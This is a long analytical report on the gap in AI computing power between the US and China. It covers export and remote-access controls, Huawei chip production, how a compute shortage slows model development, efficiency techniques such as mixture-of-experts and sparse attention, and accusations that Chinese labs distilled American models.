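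In the 2026 forecast, smuggled chips and illegally made Ascends together make up about 15% of the total, or roughly 50,000 B300 equivalents. That is less than half of what the average top-five Chinese developer has. Smuggling can supply chips not sold in China, but it probably cannot close a tenfold gap.

### Rented chips in foreign data centres

A Chinese developer can use American chips without importing them by renting capacity in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, sending its data and programs over the internet, and downloading the trained model. Until November 2026, US controls dealt mainly with where a chip went and which company received it, so an American or Malaysian company could own the chips and rent them to a Chinese customer.

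Nobody has a firm figure for how much computing power Chinese companies rent, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates how much was available to rent. American companies sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s from 2022 to the end of 2025. Subtracting the chips that went to China or to companies that offer no cloud services leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the capacity reserved for the leading American developers leaves about 9 million that were available to rent.

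Chinese developers share this market with the rest of the world, so 9 million is far above what they use. But if they rented even 5% of it, they would have about 180,000 B300 equivalents, more than a quarter of the total for the top five Chinese developers in Pilz and Khan's estimate. The capacity they might be renting is one reason estimates of Chinese computing power are so uncertain.

On 19 November 2026 the US government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will give a company headquartered in China access to a "significant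 volume" of computing power. The requirement also applies if the Chinese company becomes a customer after the chips are delivered. Officials decide on applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. An H200 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is equal to about 760 H200s, or roughly 300 B300 equivalents. An average top-five Chinese developer has 130,000 B300 equivalents, so any rental large enough for frontier training would need a licence. A customer cannot avoid the threshold by spreading its work over several sites if the operator has networked them to share the load. Small, separate sites could still do some of the work of answering users' questions, but they are a poor substitute for one large cluster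 in training.

Data centres that already had large Chinese customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to future chips. The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this second requirement if they report their shipments. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, and BIS may still change it.

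The rule has one potentially large gap because it exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or products to show each user. ByteDance and Alibaba run very large ones. The chips that rank videos can also train language models, so BIS will depend on data-centre operators to know what their customers are doing. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal are open to challenge, which could lead to disputes over past contracts.

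Chinese developers seem to have relied heavily on this route. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the rule and American companies' efforts to stop distillation as part of a sudden clampdown on methods these developers had long used. No model trained entirely under the new rule can have been released yet, so the rule's effect on the gap won't be visible for some months.

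### Chips made in China

If Washington cut off every other source of computing power, Chinese developers would depend on domestic chips, above all Huawei's Ascend series. The main manufacturer of these chips is SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Its first difficulty is lithography, the step in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which can draw very fine patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it has never been allowed to deliver one to China. SMIC uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer lines. McGuire describes SMIC as stuck at the 7-nanometre generation, while the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC makes Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips on a more advanced 4-nanometre process.

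Repeated exposures are slow, and each one is another chance for something to go wrong. This reduces the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A simple textbook model gives

yield = e^(−A × D),

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a phone chip of 1 square centimetre has a yield of 82%. An Ascend chip of about 6.7 square centimetres has a yield of 26%. A factory can therefore do good business in phone chips and still struggle with AI chips. Real yields are better than this model suggests, because designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones.

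SMIC could make a lot of Huawei's Ascend chips even with a low yield. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own factories. Roughly 80 Ascend chips fit on a wafer, so 20,000 wafers a month would produce about 19 million chips a year, of which about 5 million would work at a yield of 26%. Each Ascend 910C processor combines two of these chips, so that would be enough for about 2.5 million processors. SMIC has other customers for its advanced wafers, notably for phone chips, but wafer capacity does not look like the tightest limit on production.

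High-bandwidth memory (HBM) probably limits how many AI processors Huawei can finish. It consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, which would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. Each Huawei 910C needs eight stacks, so 2.5 million would need 20 million stacks. South Korean and American companies make nearly all the world's HBM, and the US government restricted sales to China in December 2024. The leading Chinese memory maker, CXMT, is expected to increase production substantially in 2027 and 2028. Until then, Huawei may have working processors that it cannot turn into finished products.

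Estimates of Huawei's actual output reflect this uncertainty. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026. Those chips would match about 190,000 B300s in processing speed, more than twice the roughly 80,000 B300 equivalents from Ascend chips in the forecast for 2026.

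The performance of each chip also limits how much computing power Chinese developers have. In September 2025 Huawei announced that it would release the Ascend 950 in 2026, the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. They would do about 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 trillion 8-bit calculations per second, respectively. Nvidia's B300, which began shipping in 2025, does between 4,500 and 5,000 trillion. Even if everything goes to plan, Huawei's best chip at the end of 2028 will be slightly slower than Nvidia's best chip of 2025. Huawei also said it would use memory of its own design from the 950 onwards, which could ease the HBM shortage if Huawei can make enough of it.

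Huawei tries to compensate for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips and has about 1.7 times the processing speed of an Nvidia rack with 72 B300s, but it uses more than five times as many processors and much more electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so the supply of processors and memory is a bigger problem.

Other Chinese chipmakers add to the supply. *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance's AI billions?* (Liu, 2026) reports that analysts think ByteDance's growing budget could benefit several second-tier companies, with Iluvatar CoreX best placed. Most of them face the same shortages of advanced manufacturing and memory as Huawei. They could once hope to have their designs made abroad, but the November rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for them.

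### Whether Chinese chips are catching up

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that China is "right behind us" and "very, very close". In June 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the People's Daily that Ascend chips were a generation behind American ones but that clusters could make up for it. SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to be able to make more than enough processors to meet large domestic demand, but its forecast doesn't cover the memory those processors need.

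McGuire compares total output and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. McGuire estimates that Huawei produced 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and will produce 4% as much in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output can grow quickly and still shrink relative to Nvidia's. If Nvidia's output quadrupled between 2025 and 2027, for example, Huawei's could grow by 60% and still fall from 5% to 2% of Nvidia's.

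Blablová and Rahman take a middle position. They find that Chinese hardware has been closing the gap on several measures of processing and data transfer, but they see major bottlenecks and do not expect China to overtake the West soon. Their view fits the evidence better than Huang's because, although Huawei can design a good chip, a developer needs hundreds of thousands of them, and producing that many depends on yield and memory.

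Huang has a commercial interest, since rapid Chinese progress is an argument for letting Nvidia sell in China before it loses the market. Many of those who stress the gap also favour particular policies. McGuire wants to keep the export controls, and the Institute for Progress has argued against loosening them. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, recommends technology to verify where chips are and tighter controls on memory. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* defends the controls as a way to widen the gap in computing power, and forecasts that a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, also from CSIS, is more sceptical and argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

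### How policy could change the ratio

American policy can quickly change how many new chips China gets. Before the H200 decision, the Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if Washington banned all chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. If Washington instead approved exports of the B30A, a proposed smaller version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, the estimated ratio was less than 4 to 1. These ratios cover one year's purchases, so each country's total stock of computing power would change more slowly.

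Rhodium Group projects the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms. In its looser scenario, the US government lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud providers. In the tighter one, it enforces the rules on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| US policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows quickly |
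|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Tighter | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

For any given growth in Chinese output, tighter controls leave China further behind. But Huang and other critics of the controls argue that they make Chinese output grow faster by forcing Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. If so, the comparison should be between looser controls with slow growth and tighter controls with fast growth, and the US advantage in 2030 is 5 to 1 in both cases. The controls are unlikely to have so strong an effect, because Beijing already wants domestic chips and extra demand would not relieve physical bottlenecks such as the shortage of lithography machines. Even if the critics are right, tighter controls give the United States a much larger advantage in 2027, 12 to 1 instead of 7 to 1.

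## How a shortage of computing power weakens a model

A developer short of chips may have to train a smaller model or train it on less text. It also has less computing power for reinforcement learning and experiments. After releasing the model, it can serve fewer users, so it earns less and learns less about how people use the model. Chinese developers have complained about most of these problems, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

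### Smaller or shorter pre-training

The computing power needed for a pre-training run is approximately

C = 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The formula has a 6 because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model guesses the next token and about four more when the software works out how to adjust it. If C is fixed, a developer can make N larger only by training on less text.

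*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its current generation of models, reports that V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its pre-training therefore took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations. The largest training run listed by Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), took about 5 × 10^26, or 51 times as many. The Grok 4 figure includes reinforcement learning, so the gap in pre-training alone is smaller.

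DeepSeek thinks smaller training runs have made its models less knowledgeable. Its 2025 report *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes that model's narrower world knowledge to "fewer total training FLOPs" and says the company will increase pre-training. DeepSeek later trained two versions of V4 with similar methods and almost the same amount of text, but V4-Pro took about four times as much computing power as the smaller V4-Flash. Before post-training, V4-Pro correctly answered 55% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA-Verified and V4-Flash 30%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, they scored 87.5% and 86.9%. Less pre-training seems to reduce a model's factual knowledge much more than its reasoning skill, though V4-Pro also has over five times as many total parameters, which give it more room to store facts.

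Computing power does not explain every difference in knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more chips than DeepSeek, but after post-training, DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 58% on the same factual questions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 45% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76%. The shortage hasn't kept all Chinese models small either. The Information described Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, as the largest open-source model in the world.

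The final training run also uses only a small part of a developer's computing power. An average top-five Chinese developer has the equivalent of about 130,000 B300 chips. If it ran them all on one model at 35% of their rated speed, it could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in about a day and match the computation used in all of Grok 4's training in about seven weeks. No developer could do this, because its chips are at different sites and many are being used to serve users. Still, the calculation suggests that much of the harm from the shortage occurs outside the final run.

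### Less reinforcement learning

In the V3.2 report, DeepSeek listed "insufficient computational investment during the post-training phase" as one of three main weaknesses of open-source models. It raised its post-training budget to more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. The model's scores kept improving as DeepSeek spent more on reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek expected further spending to help. If that is right, more spending would have made V3.2 stronger with the same methods. American developers publish little about their spending on reinforcement learning, so it is hard to tell how far behind DeepSeek was.

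A developer also has to train many different skills. DeepSeek created 1,827 artificial environments for V3.2, including a trip-planning task with rules about hotels, restaurants and budgets. Reinforcement learning on these tasks substantially improved the model's scores on three outside tests of tool use, whereas training only on programming and web search did not. A developer with few chips therefore has to choose which skills to improve.

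The cost of running a model can also limit how well its developer trains it to reason. DeepSeek made an experimental version of V3.2, called Speciale, that could reason at greater length before it answered. On problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, Speciale reached a rating of 2701, compared with 2386 for the standard version, but it used 77,000 tokens per problem instead of 42,000. DeepSeek limited the standard version's reasoning to reduce costs and delays, so most users got the version that was worse at these problems. Speciale was not better at everything, because its training covered only reasoning.

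Gemini 3 Pro's rating of 2708 was almost the same as Speciale's, but it used only 22,000 tokens per problem. Speciale needed three and a half times as many, which takes up more chips for each answer and makes an existing shortage worse. DeepSeek listed this inefficiency among V3.2's remaining limitations.

### Fewer experiments

Leading Chinese researchers discussed their chances of catching up at AGI-Next, a summit Tsinghua University hosted in Beijing in January 2026. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that American developers have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese developers. Lin said that OpenAI and others were putting huge resources into "next-generation research", while Chinese developers were "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand".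 Speakers put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%.

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, was more optimistic. Yao said the leading AI company could be Chinese by then, and pointed to how quickly Chinese companies had risen in electric vehicles. But Yao also thought Chinese researchers lacked "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm". This is a different explanation from a lack of chips, but the two may be connected, because a developer that can run only a few large experiments has good reason to avoid the ones most likely to fail.

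DeepSeek's design of V4 looks like an example of this caution. To reduce risk, DeepSeek kept many components that had worked in preliminary tests, even though they made the model complicated, and said it would study the design more thoroughly later to simplify it. DeepSeek doesn't say that a lack of chips was the reason, so this is weak evidence. Alibaba provides stronger evidence. During the Spring Festival holiday in February 2026, its Qwen unit suspended non-essential work across departments to free computing power for its models, according to Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026).

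Running many small experiments instead of a few large ones is a poor way to cope with scarce computing power, because some ideas show their full value only at scale. A newsletter from Epoch AI describes a comparison between the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the older LSTM. With 10^15 operations of training, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM. With 30 times as many operations, it was 26 times as efficient. A researcher who could run only the smaller test would have badly underestimated the Transformer's advantage.

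### Less capacity to serve users

In the first quarter of 2026, demand for AI computing power in China was 417% higher than a year earlier, while supply was 128% higher, so supply per unit of demand had fallen by more than half. Caixin's *How U.S. Tech Blockade Sparked China’s AI Chip Boom* (2026) attributes the growth figures to the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Between April and July, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba all paused or limited new subscriptions for individual users.

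Companies had already been restricting their services for months, as the table shows.

| Company | Restrictions and failures in early 2026, as reported by Caixin |
|---|---|
| Z.ai | Cut sales of its coding subscription to 20% of earlier levels in January, raised prices in February and March, gave refunds in April |
| Moonshot | Repeatedly restricted access to Kimi |
| DeepSeek | Suffered an outage of nearly 12 hours in late March |
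| ByteDance | Switched off a phone feature of Doubao during the Spring Festival |
| Alibaba | Stopped selling its basic coding package in April and often ran out of the premium one |
| Tencent and Baidu | Set periodic quotas on heavy use of their cloud services |

The main cause was the spread of AI agents. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said an agent needs tens or hundreds of times as many tokens per task.

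DeepSeek was also short of computing power when it launched V4 in April. It said that V4-Pro would cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*. It also expected trouble handling requests until Huawei's new Ascend 950 systems became widely available in the second half of the year, the South China Morning Post reported.

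The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic had also raised prices and limited usage to cope with demand, according to Fortune (2026). When DeepSeek tested rival models for its V4 report, Moonshot's and Z.ai's services were too busy to answer some queries, but GPT-5.4 also failed to respond to many. Rationing alone is therefore not good evidence that Chinese developers are worse off than American ones. The figures for demand and supply are better evidence of a severe shortage in China, though they don't include a comparison with the United States.

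DeepSeek's prices are hard to reconcile with a severe shortage of computing power. At launch, V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for OpenAI's model and $25 for Anthropic's. A month later DeepSeek made a 75% discount permanent, bringing the price below a dollar, while some large cloud companies raised theirs by as much as 463%, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*. A company that cannot serve its existing customers would normally raise prices. DeepSeek may have found more capacity than it expected, or it may have accepted delays to win customers.

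A developer that turns customers away loses revenue it could spend on chips. Serving the customers it keeps takes computing power that its researchers could use. More than half of China's AI computing power goes to serving users, according to Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), an account of American AI specialists' visits to 14 Chinese AI and robotics companies.

The evidence that Chinese developers lack usage data is much weaker. Huxiu estimates that Chinese services processed about 9 quadrillion tokens in February 2026, more than twice as many as the main Western suppliers. Usage data may also matter less than expected. DeepSeek took the prompts for V3.2's search and programming training tasks from the internet or generated them artificially, rather than collecting them from users.

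Chinese chips can relieve the shortage of computing power for inference sooner than the shortage for training. Chinese chipmakers have had success with inference but struggle with training, which is more complex (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*). In December, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling large volumes of user traffic for V4.1-Flash (Faisal, 2026, *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*). This could free some of DeepSeek's Nvidia chips for training. But as recently as October, Shan and Patel (2026) wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

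### How long a lag the shortage should cause

A formula converts a shortage of computing power into a lag in time. It uses effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. For example, if a new method lets a developer reach the same capability with a third of the computing power, every chip counts three times as much.

Suppose that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year and the trailing side always has R times less. The trailing side needs L years to reach the leader's current level, and in that time its effective compute must grow by a factor of R. So g^L = R, and therefore

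L = ln R / ln g.

If physical compute grows 4.5 times a year and algorithms improve 3 times a year, their combined growth, g, is 13.5 times a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power is then about 11 months behind. By one estimate, OpenAI has about 51 times as much computing power as DeepSeek, which would put DeepSeek about 18 months behind.

Both growth rates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) now estimates that training compute for leading models grows by a factor of 5 a year. For algorithms, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly 3 to 4 a year. The Epoch AI newsletter's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. That guess includes better data and post-training, which many older estimates miss or only partly capture.

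A lower growth rate for physical compute could also be justified, because R compares developers' total stocks of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, total computing capacity grew only 2.6 times in a year. Training runs have grown faster. The table shows how much these choices matter.

| Growth in physical compute per year | Improvement in algorithms per year | Lag with 10 times less compute | Lag with 51 times less compute |
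|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times | 3 times | 11 months | 18 months |
| 5 times | 3 times | 10 months | 17 months |
| 5 times | 10 times | 7 months | 12 months |
| 2.6 times | 3 times | 13 months | 23 months |
| 2.6 times | 10 times | 8 months | 14 months |

The measured lags are shorter than the formula predicts for the same shortage. The best Chinese models were probably four to six months behind in the autumn, while the table gives 7 to 13 months for a tenfold shortage. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind, and DeepSeek's own estimate in *DeepSeek-V4* was three to six months for reasoning, while the table gives 12 to 23 months for a developer with 51 times less compute. The shortage of chips is therefore large enough to explain the whole gap. How far the predicted lag exceeds the measured one depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve tenfold a year and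 physical compute grows fivefold, the predicted lag for a tenfold shortage is seven months, only about a month above the upper end of the autumn estimate. If algorithms improve fiftyfold a year, the top of Epoch's range, the predicted lag falls to five months, which is within that estimate.

### Why the calculation and the measurements differ

The American visitors to Chinese companies found an even bigger difference. They estimated that China had an eighth as much computing power as the United States, and that this should have left its models more than two years behind. The actual lag was six to eight months, so they concluded that Chinese developers were getting 4 to 7 times as much from each unit of computing power as expected.

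Much of this apparent efficiency probably comes from algorithms that both countries use. If R = 8 and computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, the formula gives a lag of 26 months when algorithms never improve, and 12 months when they improve threefold a year on both sides. Only the difference between 12 months and the actual six to eight needs an explanation specific to China.

The available evidence doesn't suggest that Chinese developers have closed the gap by putting a larger share of their chips into a single model, though in principle they could. V4-Pro's pre-training used about a fiftieth as much computing power as Grok 4's training, which is close to the ratio between DeepSeek's and OpenAI's total computing power. Individual sites differ greatly too. According to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026), Huawei's data centre at Horinger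 in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That 14-to-1 ratio gives a lag of about a year at the original growth rates.

The formula also assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms. If American developers had secret methods twice as efficient, R would in effect double and the predicted lag would be about three months longer. Even shared methods may help the Americans more, because some, like the Transformer, give larger gains in larger training runs. Both effects make the short measured lag harder to explain. At the original growth rates, a lag of five months corresponds to having a third of the effective compute. Chinese developers with a tenth of the chips must therefore be making up a factor of more than three, by using more efficient methods or learning from American models.

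Some of the difference may come from the measurements, which cover only public models. eWeek reports that Tang Jie, chief scientist of Z.ai, said at AGI-Next that the gap might in fact be widening because American companies had many unreleased models. If those models are two months ahead of the public ones and Chinese companies have no comparable unreleased models, the true lag is six to eight months, about what the formula gives with the faster estimate of algorithmic progress.

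A shortage of computing power could be large enough to explain the whole gap without being its only cause. Suppose a lack of chips alone would put Chinese models 11 months behind, better methods cut this lag to three months, and content rules add two. The measured lag would be five months. It would also be five months if the rules had no effect and better methods saved only six months.

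## How efficiency and distillation make up for missing chips

Chinese developers seem to be making up for a gap of at least a factor of three in computing power. They may be doing so partly with models that need fewer operations, partly through distillation, and partly because repeating a discovery takes less computing power than making it.

### Running only part of a model

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. DeepSeek and Moonshot instead use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides most of the network into small sub-networks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them.

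Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 896 experts in each of more than 90 layers. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), an engineering paper on running the model efficiently, describes how a small component called the router scores all 896 experts for each token and picks the best 16, after a correction that keeps the work evenly spread. Each of the 16 processes a compressed version of the token, and the model adds up their results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores. Two other experts process every token.

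Each of K3's 896 experts has about 33 million parameters, so across all layers they hold roughly 2.7 trillion of the model's 2.8 trillion. Only 16 run at a time, so K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, according to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Other recent models are similarly sparse. The figures for Kimi K2 come from arxiviq's summary of that report, also titled *Kimi K3*.

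| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters per token | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 33 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |

K3 takes about 27 times less computation to train than a dense model of the same size would on the same text, because training computation depends on the number of active parameters. The saving over a dense model of equal quality is smaller, since a dense model of K3's size would probably be more capable. The design doesn't save memory, because the chips must hold all 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up at least 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on 64 or more linked chips. A sparse model therefore eases a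 shortage of processing speed but not the shortage of high-bandwidth memory that limits Huawei.

Moonshot reports that K3's new design, data and training methods together made training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that this figure measures how much the model improved for a given amount of computing power. K2 came out about a year before K3, so the gain is slightly below the usual estimates of three to four times a year for the whole field. This doesn't suggest that Moonshot's methods are improving faster than anyone else's, though K2 may already have been more efficient than American models of its time. K3 also uses more than three times as much computation per token as K2, so Moonshot did not rely on efficiency alone.

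### Cheaper attention for long texts

Attention is the part of a model that relates each token to the ones before it. The standard version compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. AI agents require a lot of this computation, because a long programming job can produce hundreds of thousands of tokens that the model has to keep in its context.

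DeepSeek V3.2 reduces computation with sparse attention. A small component called the "lightning indexer", which takes little compute, first scores all the earlier tokens for relevance. The main attention step then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. At the end of a 128,000-token text, that is about 62 times fewer tokens than before. The total saving is smaller because the indexer still scores every earlier token.

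*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that an experimental version with sparse attention performed about as well as its predecessor and scored four points higher on one outside test of long texts. But to adapt the model to sparse attention, DeepSeek had to train it on another 944 billion tokens, about 6% as many as it used to pre-train V3.

V4 goes further by merging each group of earlier tokens into one compressed entry. Some layers compress moderately and then select the most relevant entries, while others compress heavily and use every entry. The model also keeps the most recent tokens uncompressed so that it doesn't lose nearby detail. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, for a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation as V3.2 for each new token and 10% as much memory for the earlier text. V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%.

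These savings apply to very long texts. On short ones, V4-Pro probably uses more compute per token than V3.2 because it has more active parameters. More efficient attention therefore helps most with serving agents and with reinforcement learning on long tasks, both of which Chinese developers have had to ration. It helps much less with ordinary pre-training.

DeepSeek has also reduced the delays caused by slow links between chips. The first export controls targeted the speed of these links. DeepSeek's software splits the model's experts into small groups, so that chips can work on one group while they exchange data for the next. DeepSeek measured speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for general use, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. Once the links reach a moderate speed, faster ones bring little further benefit.

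### Whether DeepSeek escaped the scaling laws

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate a model's performance to its size, the amount of text it was trained on and the computing power used to train it. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run cost only $5.6 million, which could give the impression that these laws didn't apply to the company.

Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, tested this by predicting the chip-hours needed to train V3 from its published design. A common rule is to use about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. V3 has 671 billion parameters, so the rule gives 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used. Press then estimated the computation from the roughly 38 billion parameters active for each token and got 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

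The formula C = 6 × N × D supports this result. With 38 billion active parameters (N) and 14.8 trillion tokens (D), it gives 3.4 × 10^24 operations. Finishing in 2.8 million chip-hours required an average of about a third of an H800's rated 16-bit speed, which is ordinary for a large training run. V3 needed little computation mainly because so few of its parameters are active, and a dense model of the same size would have needed about 18 times as much.

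The match between Press's estimate of the amount of text and what DeepSeek used is less convincing. Press applied the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which comes from dense models, to V3's total parameters. Applying it to the active parameters gives 0.76 trillion tokens, about a twentieth of what DeepSeek used. The calculation also predicts cost but not performance, so DeepSeek may still have got more capability out of each operation than its rivals did, through better data or distillation.

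### How distillation works and what it can transfer

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model (the teacher) and trains a weaker model (the student) to reproduce the answers. This gives the student worked solutions that it might otherwise have needed many failed attempts to find. The teacher can also score the student's own attempts so that reinforcement learning can favour the best ones.

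A developer that controls both models can transfer more. At each point in a text, a model gives every possible next token a probability. The student can learn to match all of these probabilities by minimising

KL = Σ s(x) × ln(s(x) / t(x)),

where s(x) and t(x) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token x, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. KL is zero only when the two models agree completely. An outside customer normally sees just the words that the teacher chose, which contain much less information.

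DeepSeek distils its own models in this way. For V4, it trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming, then trained a single model to imitate them all. The word "distillation" in a Chinese technical report is therefore not evidence of copying from an American model. DeepSeek's results with V3.2 also suggest how much distillation can achieve. Student models trained on its specialists' output were only slightly weaker than the specialists, and further reinforcement learning effectively removed the difference. But those students started from the same base model as their teachers, and DeepSeek could generate as much data as it wanted.

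A lab distilling another company's model can learn only from the answers that model gives. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason for K3's weak results in hacking tests, since Anthropic's safety filters block advanced hacking requests. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Safety filters are unlikely to explain why K3 scored only 23.4% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%.

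Distillation is also a poor substitute for pre-training. Anthropic has accused operators linked to Alibaba of holding 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models, the largest campaign it knows of. If each exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be 144 billion tokens, or less than half a percent of V4-Pro's pre-training text. Post-training needs far fewer examples. DeepSeek used about 85,000 prompts to train V3.2 for agentic tasks, though the model made many attempts at them. A campaign of a few million exchanges could therefore matter a great deal for programming and tool use, but the developer would still need its own chips to build the underlying model.

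### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to distil its models, according to Mahmood's testimony to a House committee. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba followed in June, in a letter described in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

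On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA named six Chinese AI companies in a joint advisory. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They also argued that DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure leaves out the cost of data it obtained through distillation.

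| Company | Accuser | Alleged scale | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot | Anthropic | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Agents, programming, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Anthropic | Over 13 million exchanges | Agentic programming, tool use |
| Alibaba | Anthropic | Over 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks | Claude's capabilities, for the Qwen models |
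| Z.ai | US agencies | Billions of tokens | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |
| StepFun | US agencies | No figure reported | Reasoning and programming |

DeepSeek's alleged campaign, the smallest with a published count, included an unusual request. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude write harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer users away from such subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using an American model to help it comply with Chinese content rules.

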